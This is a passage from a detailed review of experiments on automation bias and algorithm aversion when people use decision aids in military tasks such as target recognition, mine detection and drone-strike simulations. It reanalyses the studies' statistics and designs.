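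A hypothetical example shows how much of this comes from dependence on the aid. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time after a long look and 65% after a short one, and the aid's errors are independent of the person's. After a long look, the person sides with the aid in a random half of their disagreements.

| | Long look, sides with aid in 50% of disagreements | Short look, still 50% | Short look, 90% |
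|---|---|---|---|
| 95% reliable aid | 87.5% correct | 80% correct | 92% correct |
| 60% reliable aid | 70% correct | 62.5% correct | 60.5% correct |

When the aid is good, depending on it more outweighs the loss from having less time to look. Performance with the poor aid falls by 9.5 points, 7.5 because people see less and two because they depend on the aid more. A drop in performance with an unreliable aid is therefore weak evidence that a deadline causes automation bias, because most of the drop could occur even if people used the aid exactly as before.

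Rice and Keller had already reported the benefit of time pressure with reliable aids in another 2009 paper. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) reports that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure did as well as the aid or better. Those who did better must have rejected at least some of its wrong advice, since copying every answer would only have matched its score.

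The title of a later paper, *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012), gives one explanation. In the example, the person with a long look and the 95% aid loses 7.5 points by following the aid inconsistently, for no good reason. Always following it would remove that loss. Tunstall and Rice also found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people who can find the target themselves gain less from deferring to the aid.

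Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be a way of "eradicating the problem of under-dependence" on highly reliable aids. But military operators are there partly to catch the aid's rare errors, and a deadline short enough to stop them from overruling good advice will also make it harder for them to recognize bad advice.

The most informative experiment in this group examined how people used an aid after time pressure was removed. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University searched for targets in two sessions, each either hurried or unhurried, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again, and they kept complying with the aid even when they had more time to overrule it.

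A lack of time can't explain why these students deferred to the aid in the second session, when they weren't rushed. They had learned from experience that accepting its answers worked, and they kept doing so when they could have checked more. This was a good habit with a 95% reliable aid. It would become automation bias if the aid got worse and they kept deferring, as might happen to a crew that trained under time pressure with a good aid and later faced an enemy who could deceive its sensors.

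Other researchers have not found the same benefit. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey analyzed results from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds per image. In half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. They detected targets better with ten seconds and did worse with the aid than without it. The researchers point out that even a reliable aid may not help people who are already about as accurate as the aid. A deadline that encouraged such people to defer to the aid would do little to improve their accuracy.

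Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, found that a shorter time limit improved accuracy, but their result is hard to interpret. Twenty-four students supervised a simulated drone while recognition software drew red boxes around supposed targets in its images. The software was right 80% or 40% of the time, and students had five or ten seconds to correct the boxes. With the better software, accuracy was 86% at five seconds and 78% at ten. With the worse software, it was 85% at five seconds and 86% at ten. The overall advantage for the shorter limit was statistically significant.

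The students took less than three seconds on average under every condition, so even the five-second limit may have put little pressure on them. Liu and his co-authors suggest that ten seconds was long enough for attention to wander, and that some students ran out of time at five seconds, in which case the software accepted its own boxes. With an 80% reliable aid, doing nothing would usually have produced the right answer. Such a time-out would look like dependence in the data, although the student had made no decision.

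### Whether an explanation offsets the deadline

Showing people the reasoning behind advice helped in several of the experiments without extra time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether it could also reduce the effects of time pressure. In another vehicle-assignment task from the University of Western Australia, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice, and the aid showed either more or less of its reasoning.

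The shorter limit made participants less accurate and increased their workload. More transparent advice made them more accurate and increased their trust, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. Transparency can still help under time pressure, since a display can raise accuracy at both limits without narrowing the gap between them. But reading an explanation leaves someone with 12 seconds less time to examine the evidence.

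In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter time limit, and treat this as a sign of over-reliance. It could equally mean that 12 seconds was too short to compare the vehicles. Participants should have rejected less of the correct advice if they had become readier to accept any advice, and more of it if they had only become worse at the comparison.

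Salatino and her colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the deadline or the AI's recommendation on these rates.

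The share of attacks doesn't measure dependence on the AI, so this result is not good evidence that participants resisted it. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the dilemmas and holding fire in the rest, participants could have followed it much more often with four seconds to decide without changing the share of attacks. The clear-cut scenarios left little room for an effect in either direction.

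Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions with the AI (69 instead of 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and under the shorter time limit (71 instead of 73). Salatino and her co-authors link the effect of the time limit to over-reliance on the AI, but people may feel less responsible for a rushed decision even without the AI.

### Comparison with real deadlines

| Experiment | Decision | Longer limit | Shorter limit |
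|---|---|---|---|
| Boussemart and colleagues | Strike plan | 5 minutes | 90 seconds to replan |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Choice of vehicle | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Salatino and colleagues | Whether to attack | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues | Targets in an image | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |

The artillery task allowed ten seconds, and a survey experiment on targeting used limits of seven and ten seconds. Real engagements usually allow more time. In the air-defense example, the crew has seven and a half minutes as the aircraft approaches. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometers away at 300 meters a second leaves about 80 seconds. In *dynamic targeting*, which means attacking targets that appear or move after planning has finished, the limit depends on the target. If a launcher will drive away in 15 minutes and a weapon needs eight minutes to reach it, seven minutes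 are left to decide.

But those minutes have to cover detection, identification, approval and firing, often by several people with other targets to handle. The laboratory limits are therefore closer to one person's share of the work than to the length of an engagement. An operator who has watched a track for several minutes may also need only a few seconds to judge a new recommendation about it. The laboratory limits are more rigid, however, because a student can't use time from the next trial, whereas a crew with 15 seconds per aircraft can spend three minutes on a doubtful one if it neglects eleven others.

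The length of a time limit matters less than how it compares with the time checking takes. Ninety seconds was short for a new strike plan, while five seconds was apparently ample for Liu's images. The default when time runs out also matters. Liu's software accepted its own selection, and Salatino's moved on to the next scenario without an attack. In a real system, the first rule would turn hesitation into commission errors and the second into missed targets, regardless of how much the operator trusted the aid.

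### Evidence that would show bias

To show that time pressure increases bias, a researcher would have to test people with and without the aid at both a shorter and a longer time limit, and include enough wrong advice to measure how often they follow it. The unaided results show how much people can see in the time available, and so how much they should rely on the aid. Bias has increased only if their reliance beyond that level is greater at the shorter limit.

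Suppose that people have an unaided d′ of 1.5 and follow 57% of false alerts at the longer time limit, but follow 80% at the shorter one. If their unaided d′ is still 1.5 at the shorter limit, they are now giving the aid too much weight. If it has dropped to 0.75, they should be following 93% of false alerts, so at 80% they are relying on the aid too little.

Recording what people look at would also help. In the luggage experiment, participants saw the whole image briefly and then had to uncover it with the mouse, so the researchers knew how much of it each participant had searched. Under the shorter time limit, participants uncovered less of the images that contained no target. If people with an aid stopped searching earlier than people without one, while they still had seconds left, and missed a weapon in the part they had left covered, lack of time would not be a convincing explanation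 for the miss.

A variation on the retention experiment would test the habit directly. Students would first work under a deadline with an aid that was right 95% of the time. They would then have plenty of time with an aid that was right only 60% of the time, and feedback would let them notice the change. A comparison group would use the same aids in the same order, but with plenty of time throughout. If the students who started under a deadline went on accepting more wrong advice than the comparison group, the time pressure would have given them a bias that remained after it was removed.

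## Imagery analysts and machine-learning recognition aids

Analysts who examine sonar, satellite or drone images often have more pictures than they can study closely, though they rarely work to a ten-second limit. Recognition software can help by drawing a box around each possible target, often with a label and a score. Much of this software now relies on a *trained classifier*, usually a neural network. Its developers give it many labeled examples and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the rules it applies, so even the developers may be unable to explain why it marked one truck and not another.

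### Errors that people may not expect

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes several weaknesses of image-recognition networks. A network can outperform people on pictures that resemble its training examples but do much worse when the scene changes. Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can alter its classification, and small stickers on a stop sign can lead a self-driving car to misidentify the sign. An analyst who knows that haze hides vehicles can guess when a colleague will miss one, but may be unable to predict when a classifier will.

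Simple models of dependence assume that the aid's errors are independent of the person's. When both judge the same picture, their errors may overlap more than chance would predict, or less. Suppose that an analyst working alone finds 75 of 100 vehicles, and that a classifier marks 80. The value of the analyst's own search depends on which 20 the classifier leaves unmarked:

| The 20 unmarked vehicles | Analyst would find alone | Total found if the analyst searches as carefully as before |
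|---|---|---|
| Harder than average for people | 10 | 90 |
| No harder or easier than average | 15 | 95 |
| Easy for people | 20 | 100 |

The overlap also affects how researchers measure omission errors. If analysts with the classifier find 10 of the 20 unmarked vehicles, the aid has caused no omissions in the first case, five in the second and ten in the third. A researcher who knows only that people find 75% of vehicles on average can't tell these cases apart, so the experiment needs an unaided group that searches the same pictures.

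Most of the experiments avoid this problem by simulating the classifier. The researchers choose which pictures it gets wrong, so its mistakes don't have to be on the hardest ones. This makes the effect of a wrong box easier to measure, but it removes the unfamiliar pattern of errors that makes real classifiers hard to work with.

*Evaluating Operator Performance in Aided Airborne Mine Detection* compares people with real software on infrared images taken from the air. The software was an anomaly detector, which flags places that differ from their surroundings, not a trained network. Earlier studies had found that human analysts were better at finding mines than such detectors and more sophisticated ones. The paper therefore examines when human vision adds most to the software, which average accuracy scores for each would not show.

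### Looking for mines in sonar images

Navies search for mines with sonar, which produces large numbers of seafloor images full of mine-sized objects. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use a recognition aid better when they know if its errors tend to be misses or false alarms. The 70 participants were novices recruited at Dalhousie University in Canada. Half of the images contained a mine, and participants clicked either on the object they thought was a mine or on a "no mine" button.

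The aid was simulated and drew a rectangle around each supposed mine. It was right 83% of the time at both of its settings:

| Setting | Mines missed | False alarms on mine-free images |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 11 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| High false-alarm rate | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

Every participant used both settings, but only half were told which one was in use. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the high setting, and their response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Informed participants' bias barely changed. Because mines were equally common at both settings, Knocton and her co-authors suggest that the uninformed participants were copying the aid's bias, a form of automation bias.

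If participants did copy the aid's shift in bias, they copied only a small part of it, since the aid's bias moved by about 0.49 between the settings, more than four times as far as theirs. The level of their bias is more surprising than the change, because an ideal user would have had a bias close to 0 at both settings. If the published scores are on the usual scale, a bias of 1.0 to 1.1 and accuracy of 81% to 82% imply that participants found only about 65% of the mines and gave false reports on about 1% of the mine-free images. This estimate is rough because it combines group averages, but it suggests that participants rejected nearly all of the false boxes and many of the correct ones, which would be disuse of the aid.

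The aid did not improve accuracy either. Participants were right 70% of the time in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. With the aid at the high setting, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in the second unaided block. If their errors were independent of the aid's, ideal use of either setting would have raised accuracy to about 90%.

Informed participants trusted the aid more, which Knocton and colleagues treat as a benefit. However, according to the script, false alarms would occur on 24% or 12% of trials. Those were the rates for mine-free images, and the rates across all trials were half as high. Anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced, so the extra trust did not come from an accurate understanding of the aid. Being open about the aid's errors may have been enough to increase trust.

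A later experiment with a similar task added a supposedly human adviser. Fifty students recorded a first impression of each sonar image, saw advice from a simulated aid and a "co-commander", and then gave a final answer. The students thought the co-commander was another participant in the next room, but the researchers had programmed the co-commander's advice. The aid was right about 70% of the time and the co-commander 73%. The aid's errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other.

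Students' trust in the aid declined during the session, and the kind of error the aid made had no significant effect on that trust. But students with the miss-prone aid trusted the co-commander more than other students did, and only they grew more confident in themselves. Students received no feedback during the main task, so this group may have concluded that they and the co-commander were finding mines the aid had missed.

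When there are two possible answers and a student's two advisers disagree, one of them always agrees with the student. This could encourage students to ignore advice, though doing so is not necessarily a mistake. If the advisers are equally good and their errors are independent, their conflicting advice gives the student no reason to change the original answer. If both advisers contradict the student, the combined evidence is about 6 to 1 against the student's answer, so a student who is right 80% of the time alone, or 4 to 1, should switch.

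### Boxes in a visual search

The largest set of experiments comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. Each worker judged 120 images, 60% of which contained a T. In four of the five experiments, a simulated classifier drew a blue box around the supposed target. The researchers matched the positions and shades of the letters across conditions, so targets the classifier missed were no harder to see than those it marked.

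Without an aid, 37 workers were right about 80% of the time and missed 26% of the targets. The next experiment used 208 workers with a "master" qualification, which the recruitment website gives to people with a record of good work. A later experiment showed the same images and boxes to workers who did not need the qualification. These are the results for that experiment's neutral instructions, which simply asked workers to do their best on every image:

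| Aid's accuracy | Unmarked targets missed: qualified / other workers | False boxes accepted: qualified / other workers | Overall accuracy: qualified / other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% / 72% | 6% / 59% | 91% / 83% |
| 80% | 33% / 80% | 3% / 67% | 93% / 87% |
| 90% | 48% / 70% | 11% / 45% | 96% / 92% |

Both groups missed more unmarked targets, meaning targets in images with no box at all, than the unaided workers did, even though a careful search could have found them. The difference between qualified and other workers is at least as important. With the 70% aid, the other workers accepted false boxes about ten times as often, although checking a box meant looking at one letter.

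Part of the apparent harm to the other workers may come from how the researchers screened out careless people, removing anyone who scored below 60% or failed several attention checks. Someone who clicks at random without an aid will usually score below 60%, but an equally careless person who copies a 70% reliable aid will score at least 70% and stay in the data. The researchers excluded more than a third of the unaided workers, compared with about an eighth in the later experiment. The aided group therefore probably included more people who weren't trying, which makes the aid look more harmful than it was.

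Matzen and colleagues conclude that even an aid that was right half the time helped, because workers using it scored 87%, compared with 80% for workers without an aid. But the aided workers had the master qualification, which the unaided workers weren't required to have, so some of the gain may reflect better workers.

Some decline in searching is also sensible. With the 90% aid, only four of the 48 images without a box contained a target, compared with 12 of 48 with the 70% aid. Workers who searched these images less thoroughly were responding to real evidence that targets were rare, even if they didn't know the exact numbers. A worker with the 90% aid missed a high share of the unmarked targets, about two of four, but overall accuracy improved greatly to 96%, or about five errors in 120 images.

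### How people missed the classifier's errors

Response times help explain the two kinds of error. In an experiment with 587 workers, people who accepted false boxes answered faster than people who rejected them, which suggests that they had not looked closely at the letter. But workers who missed an unmarked target took about as long as those who found one. They seem to have searched and either failed or given up, rather than skipped the search.

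Individual workers behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. When all the aid's errors were false boxes, most workers rejected most or all of them, but a minority accepted almost every one. Five workers did so with the 70% aid and eleven with the 90% aid, in groups of roughly 30.

A few obvious errors seemed to keep workers alert. With the 90% aid, they rejected 89% of false boxes when two-thirds of the aid's errors were false boxes and the rest were missed targets, but only 50% when one-third were false boxes. They also found more of the unmarked targets when false boxes were the more common error (44% versus 26%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Workers could check a false box at a glance, unlike the false alarms in Dixon's gauge task.

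Matzen's last two experiments, with about 300 workers each, changed the instructions. The most useful instruction stressed the importance of correctly classifying images *without* a target. Workers who received it found 51%, 36% and 38% of unmarked targets with the 70%, 80% and 90% aids, compared with 28%, 20% and 30% for workers given neutral instructions. Workers told to watch for targets the aid had missed found only 30% to 32% of them.

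This difference is odd, because the second instruction describes the error more directly. Perhaps the first gave workers a definite task, which was to confirm that each image without a box was empty. A warning about the aid's errors leaves people to decide when to act on it.

### When the viewer knows the object

Viewers can easily reject a false box only if they can recognize what is inside it. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, tested this with photographs relevant to nuclear inspections. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers used at some power plants, among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80% of the time. Most participants were online workers, but the researchers also recruited a few of Sandia's own nuclear fuel experts.

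Both groups did better when the aid was right. When it boxed the wrong structure or missed a tower, the online workers did worse than they had without an aid. The experts did no worse than without one. They were better at rejecting false boxes than at finding unmarked towers, but they found unmarked towers about as well as they did alone.

The result fits the idea that people defer to an aid when they can't judge the evidence themselves. Accepting the aid's box may be reasonable for a novice who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like, since the aid is usually right. The experts seemed unaffected, but this is less certain because a modest loss in performance could easily go undetected in a small group. They were also looking for something very familiar. Gastelum and colleagues expect that experienced inspectors may behave more like novices when they examine unfamiliar equipment, and the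 same could happen to an imagery analyst who sees a new type of launcher.

The researchers recommend setting classifiers to produce more false boxes and fewer misses, because false boxes are easier to correct and analysts can ask colleagues about doubtful ones. This advice makes sense if there are few false boxes and the analyst has time. In Monfort's tank search, though, false icons led people to overlook more of the real tanks. Neither Sandia task required people to examine a scene with dozens of boxes.

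### Labels on a gunner's screen

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested labels on video instead of boxes on still images. Each of 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner operating a weapon by remote control. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person approached the gunner's colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated those of recognition software, and others had none.

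| Label | Correct decisions, clear video (54 cadets) | Correct decisions, blurred video (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The researchers attribute these figures to one of their two sets of clips, but the figures match the averages across both sets. The labels had no significant effect in either round, although the samples were too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. In the blurred round, participants said in 45% of their responses about wrong labels that the label had negatively affected their decision.

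The experiment used as many wrong labels as correct ones, so a label gave no information about the object and the cadets had good reason to ignore it. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Automation bias is most likely when a classifier is usually right, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people would defer to one that is right 95% of the time.

Better labels could have helped a great deal, because the cadets made many errors on their own. The researchers seem to have misread their figures when they infer that cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear round, cadets decided correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. Those percentages fit the overall accuracy of 77.6% only if they mean that 96% of the decisions to hold fire and 69% of the decisions to shoot were correct.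 If half the clips showed an armed person, the cadets shot about 94% of the armed people and 42% of the unarmed ones. Most of the wrongful shootings seem to have involved a man with an unusually shaped camera.

A recognition aid can also affect identification through what it fails to mark. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave soldiers an aid that was more likely to detect one type of target than another. If such an aid marked 90% of enemies and 50% of friends, and the two were equally common, a marked target would be an enemy 64% of the time and an unmarked one would be a friend 83% of the time, even though the aid doesn't identify targets. A soldier who knows about this difference can use it, but one who doesn't may think a mark means only that someone is there.

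### Scores on unfamiliar pictures

Many classifiers give each box a score that can serve as a confidence display. In one experiment that varied both confidence and accuracy, people performed worst and took longest when the classifier's confidence was high but its accuracy was low.

Unfamiliar scenes can produce that combination. A classifier that has to choose among "tank", "truck" and "launcher" will give a combine harvester one of those labels, possibly with a high score. Suppose that boxes with a score of 90% are labeled correctly nine times in ten for familiar objects, but that in a new region 300 of every 1,000 such boxes surround objects that none of the labels fit. Only 630 of the 1,000 labels, or 63%, are then correct.

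That lowers the strength of evidence an analyst should need to overrule a label, from 9 to 1 down to about 1.7 to 1. But using the lower threshold for every box would also be a mistake, because the labels on familiar objects are as reliable as before. The analyst needs to know which objects resemble the training examples, and the score doesn't show this.

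## Survey experiments with the public and with cadets

Survey experiments test how much people depend on an aid before they have seen it succeed or fail, when they can judge it only by its description and by what they already think of AI. Hundreds or thousands of people do a short task, usually online, receive advice said to come from an AI or a person, and decide whether to change their answer.

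### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments had 9,016 respondents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study appeared in a journal in 2024. Each respondent went through four steps:

1. They learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
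2. They practiced on five clear pictures, with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. They judged ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. The features were partly hidden in the five easier rounds, and one was completely hidden in the five harder ones.
4. After most answers, they read the verdict of an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer.

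The message also said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still in testing and training. The wording was the same for the AI and the human. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was no more reliable than a coin toss, whatever its label. Respondents could not have known this, because they received feedback only during practice.

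Most of the respondents were probably guessing as well. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and their scores varied only slightly more than guesses would (a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with 1.12). The practice pictures were clear and had no time limit, so many respondents must have misunderstood the task or not tried.

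Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If few people abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, respondents switched in about 46% of disagreements. This is hard to call automation bias, because someone who can't tell the aircraft apart should accept advice from any adviser who seems better than chance. These respondents instead kept their own guess in more than half of disagreements.

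Participants responded to the advice in sensible ways, but only slightly. Describing the adviser as thoroughly tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 1.6 points when it was a human. People who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

### The curve of AI knowledge

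Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is that people's reliance on AI advice depends on their background in AI. They scored each respondent from 0 to 1 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with almost no background to avoid AI advice, and people with a little to rely on it too much, because beginners tend to overestimate their own understanding (the *Dunning–Kruger effect*). People with the most background would rely on it about the right amount. Their statistical model seems to support this. The probability of switching after AI advice is 20% for the lowest scores, peaks at 25% and drops to 16% for the highest.

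However, this measure counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The curve therefore shows how much influence the AI had, and a low switching rate among experts could mean that they rejected good advice as well as bad.

The drop to 16% is also doubtful. Judging by the published coefficients, 16% is the model's prediction for someone with an index score of 1, but no respondent scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The model peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so its downward slope depends on a small minority. The raw averages peaked earlier, near the average score of 0.23.

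Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how often respondents who did poorly during practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among those with little AI background, about 50% of these switches were corrections, as one would expect from guesswork and random advice. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background. If this pattern holds up with more people at the top of the scale, it would be better evidence than the curve that background helps people use an AI's advice well.

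### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 of these cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although others had already tested cadets and serving personnel. They analyzed errors only for AI advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to find the right answer.

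| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second pair of rates is about twice the first, mainly because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could be misled. It also adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Even this comparison understates the difference between the groups, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

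Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets could do the task without help. Someone who is right 77% of the time has good reason to doubt an adviser who may be less accurate, whereas someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by switching to the adviser's answer. The cadets could therefore have followed wrong advice less often than the public even if both groups were equally sensible about when to rely on advice.

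The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five pictures with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill, since someone guessing would get four or five right 19% of the time. The adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in ability. A fairer comparison would use only members of the public who did well in practice, and the researchers already have the data for it.

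The two groups also differed in other ways:

- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of plausible mistakes by AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little.
- The cadets all attended one American institution and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men.
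- The cadets volunteered, in return for a tiny course bonus, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain this. The cadets scored much higher on the background index (0.41 versus 0.25), but in a model that controlled for group, the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

The cadets also responded more to the adviser's description. They switched after 8.5% of messages from a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6% of messages from one still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (Overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high, without explanation.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' greater response as a sign of justified confidence in the system, but it may just show that they read the message. In real life, testing would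 be a good reason for trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so heeding it couldn't improve anyone's results.

### Counting algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is better. It is a form of disuse, and Kahn and colleagues argue that it can do as much harm as automation bias. Their example is the *Vincennes*, whose crew, by their account, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the Iranian aircraft as an airliner.

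Kahn and colleagues report nearly the same rate of algorithm aversion among cadets and the public. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups.

The numbers don't support either conclusion, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent, although the researchers say they selected rounds in which it contradicted the respondent. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, so about 1,580 easy rounds had advice. Random advice would have contradicted the respondent's first answer in only about 790 of these, but the published total is 1,592.

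The paper inflates aversion by defining following advice as switching to it. A respondent who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice. Since the advice was right about half the time, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would have an aversion rate of about 50%, the highest rate anyone could expect.

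A rough correction changes the picture. Assume again that people were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, and that half of the advice was right:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted as aversion | 718 | 229 |
| Of these, rounds in which the person and the AI were both right | about 414 | about 199 |
| Correct advice that contradicted the person and was rejected | about 304 | about 30 |
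| Correct advice that contradicted the person, in total | about 382 | about 59 |

On these figures, the public rejected about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the cadets rejected about half. The cadets' estimate is particularly uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. Still, the cadets may have been considerably less averse than the public, as one of the paper's hypotheses predicted.

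A respondent can reject an AI's advice without disliking algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent might keep an answer simply out of confidence in it. The best check is to compare the AI with the human analyst, and both groups treated the two similarly. The cadets switched after 6.5% of the AI's messages and 6.1% of the human's, and the public after 12.1% and 11.1%, so both groups were reluctant to change their answers whichever source advised them.

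Other recent studies also show little sign of a special aversion to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human as an adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes can't be scored as bias or aversion. In a study outside the military, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch had people choose between an AI's advice and a newspaper ethicist's, and 57% preferred the AI's.

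### Random advice about drone strikes

People deferred to a machine much more often in a simulation of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture that meant "enemy" or "civilian". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

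Participants completed 12 of these trials without feedback. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, contradicted the participant in half of them, whether or not the participant was right. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

| | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 people online |
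|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people reversed 65% of their answers when the machine that disagreed with them gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 68% when it was an animated humanoid. The results may therefore apply to ordinary screen displays as well as to robots.

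After the robot's advice, accuracy over all trials fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. The larger drop in UC Merced's own account of the research, from about 70% right to about 50%, applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. In the other half, participants almost always kept their answer.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust unreliable AI, and point out that participants might have been expected to discount an adviser that disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials gave participants little evidence that the robot was unreliable. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate robot in about a third of trials. Getting exactly six disagreements in 12 is only about twice as likely with a random robot as with the accurate one, and participants learned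 the total only at the end.

Participants also could not check anything, because the symbols had disappeared and they had only their memory to rely on. The students who viewed the Fort Sill slides had the same difficulty. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale), and in both experiments people were less confident in the answers they reversed than in those they kept. Deferring to the robot when unsure would have been sensible if it had been as good as they thought, but they were mistaken to think so highly of it when they knew almost nothing about it.

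It's less clear whether participants rejected its worst advice. The laboratory averages imply that students reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. For the online group, the same calculation gives 70% and 62%, which would mean that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse right answers, and the published figures don't explain the discrepancy.

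People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. If this holds for real decisions, wrong advice to attack would mislead people less often than wrong advice to hold fire. But Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

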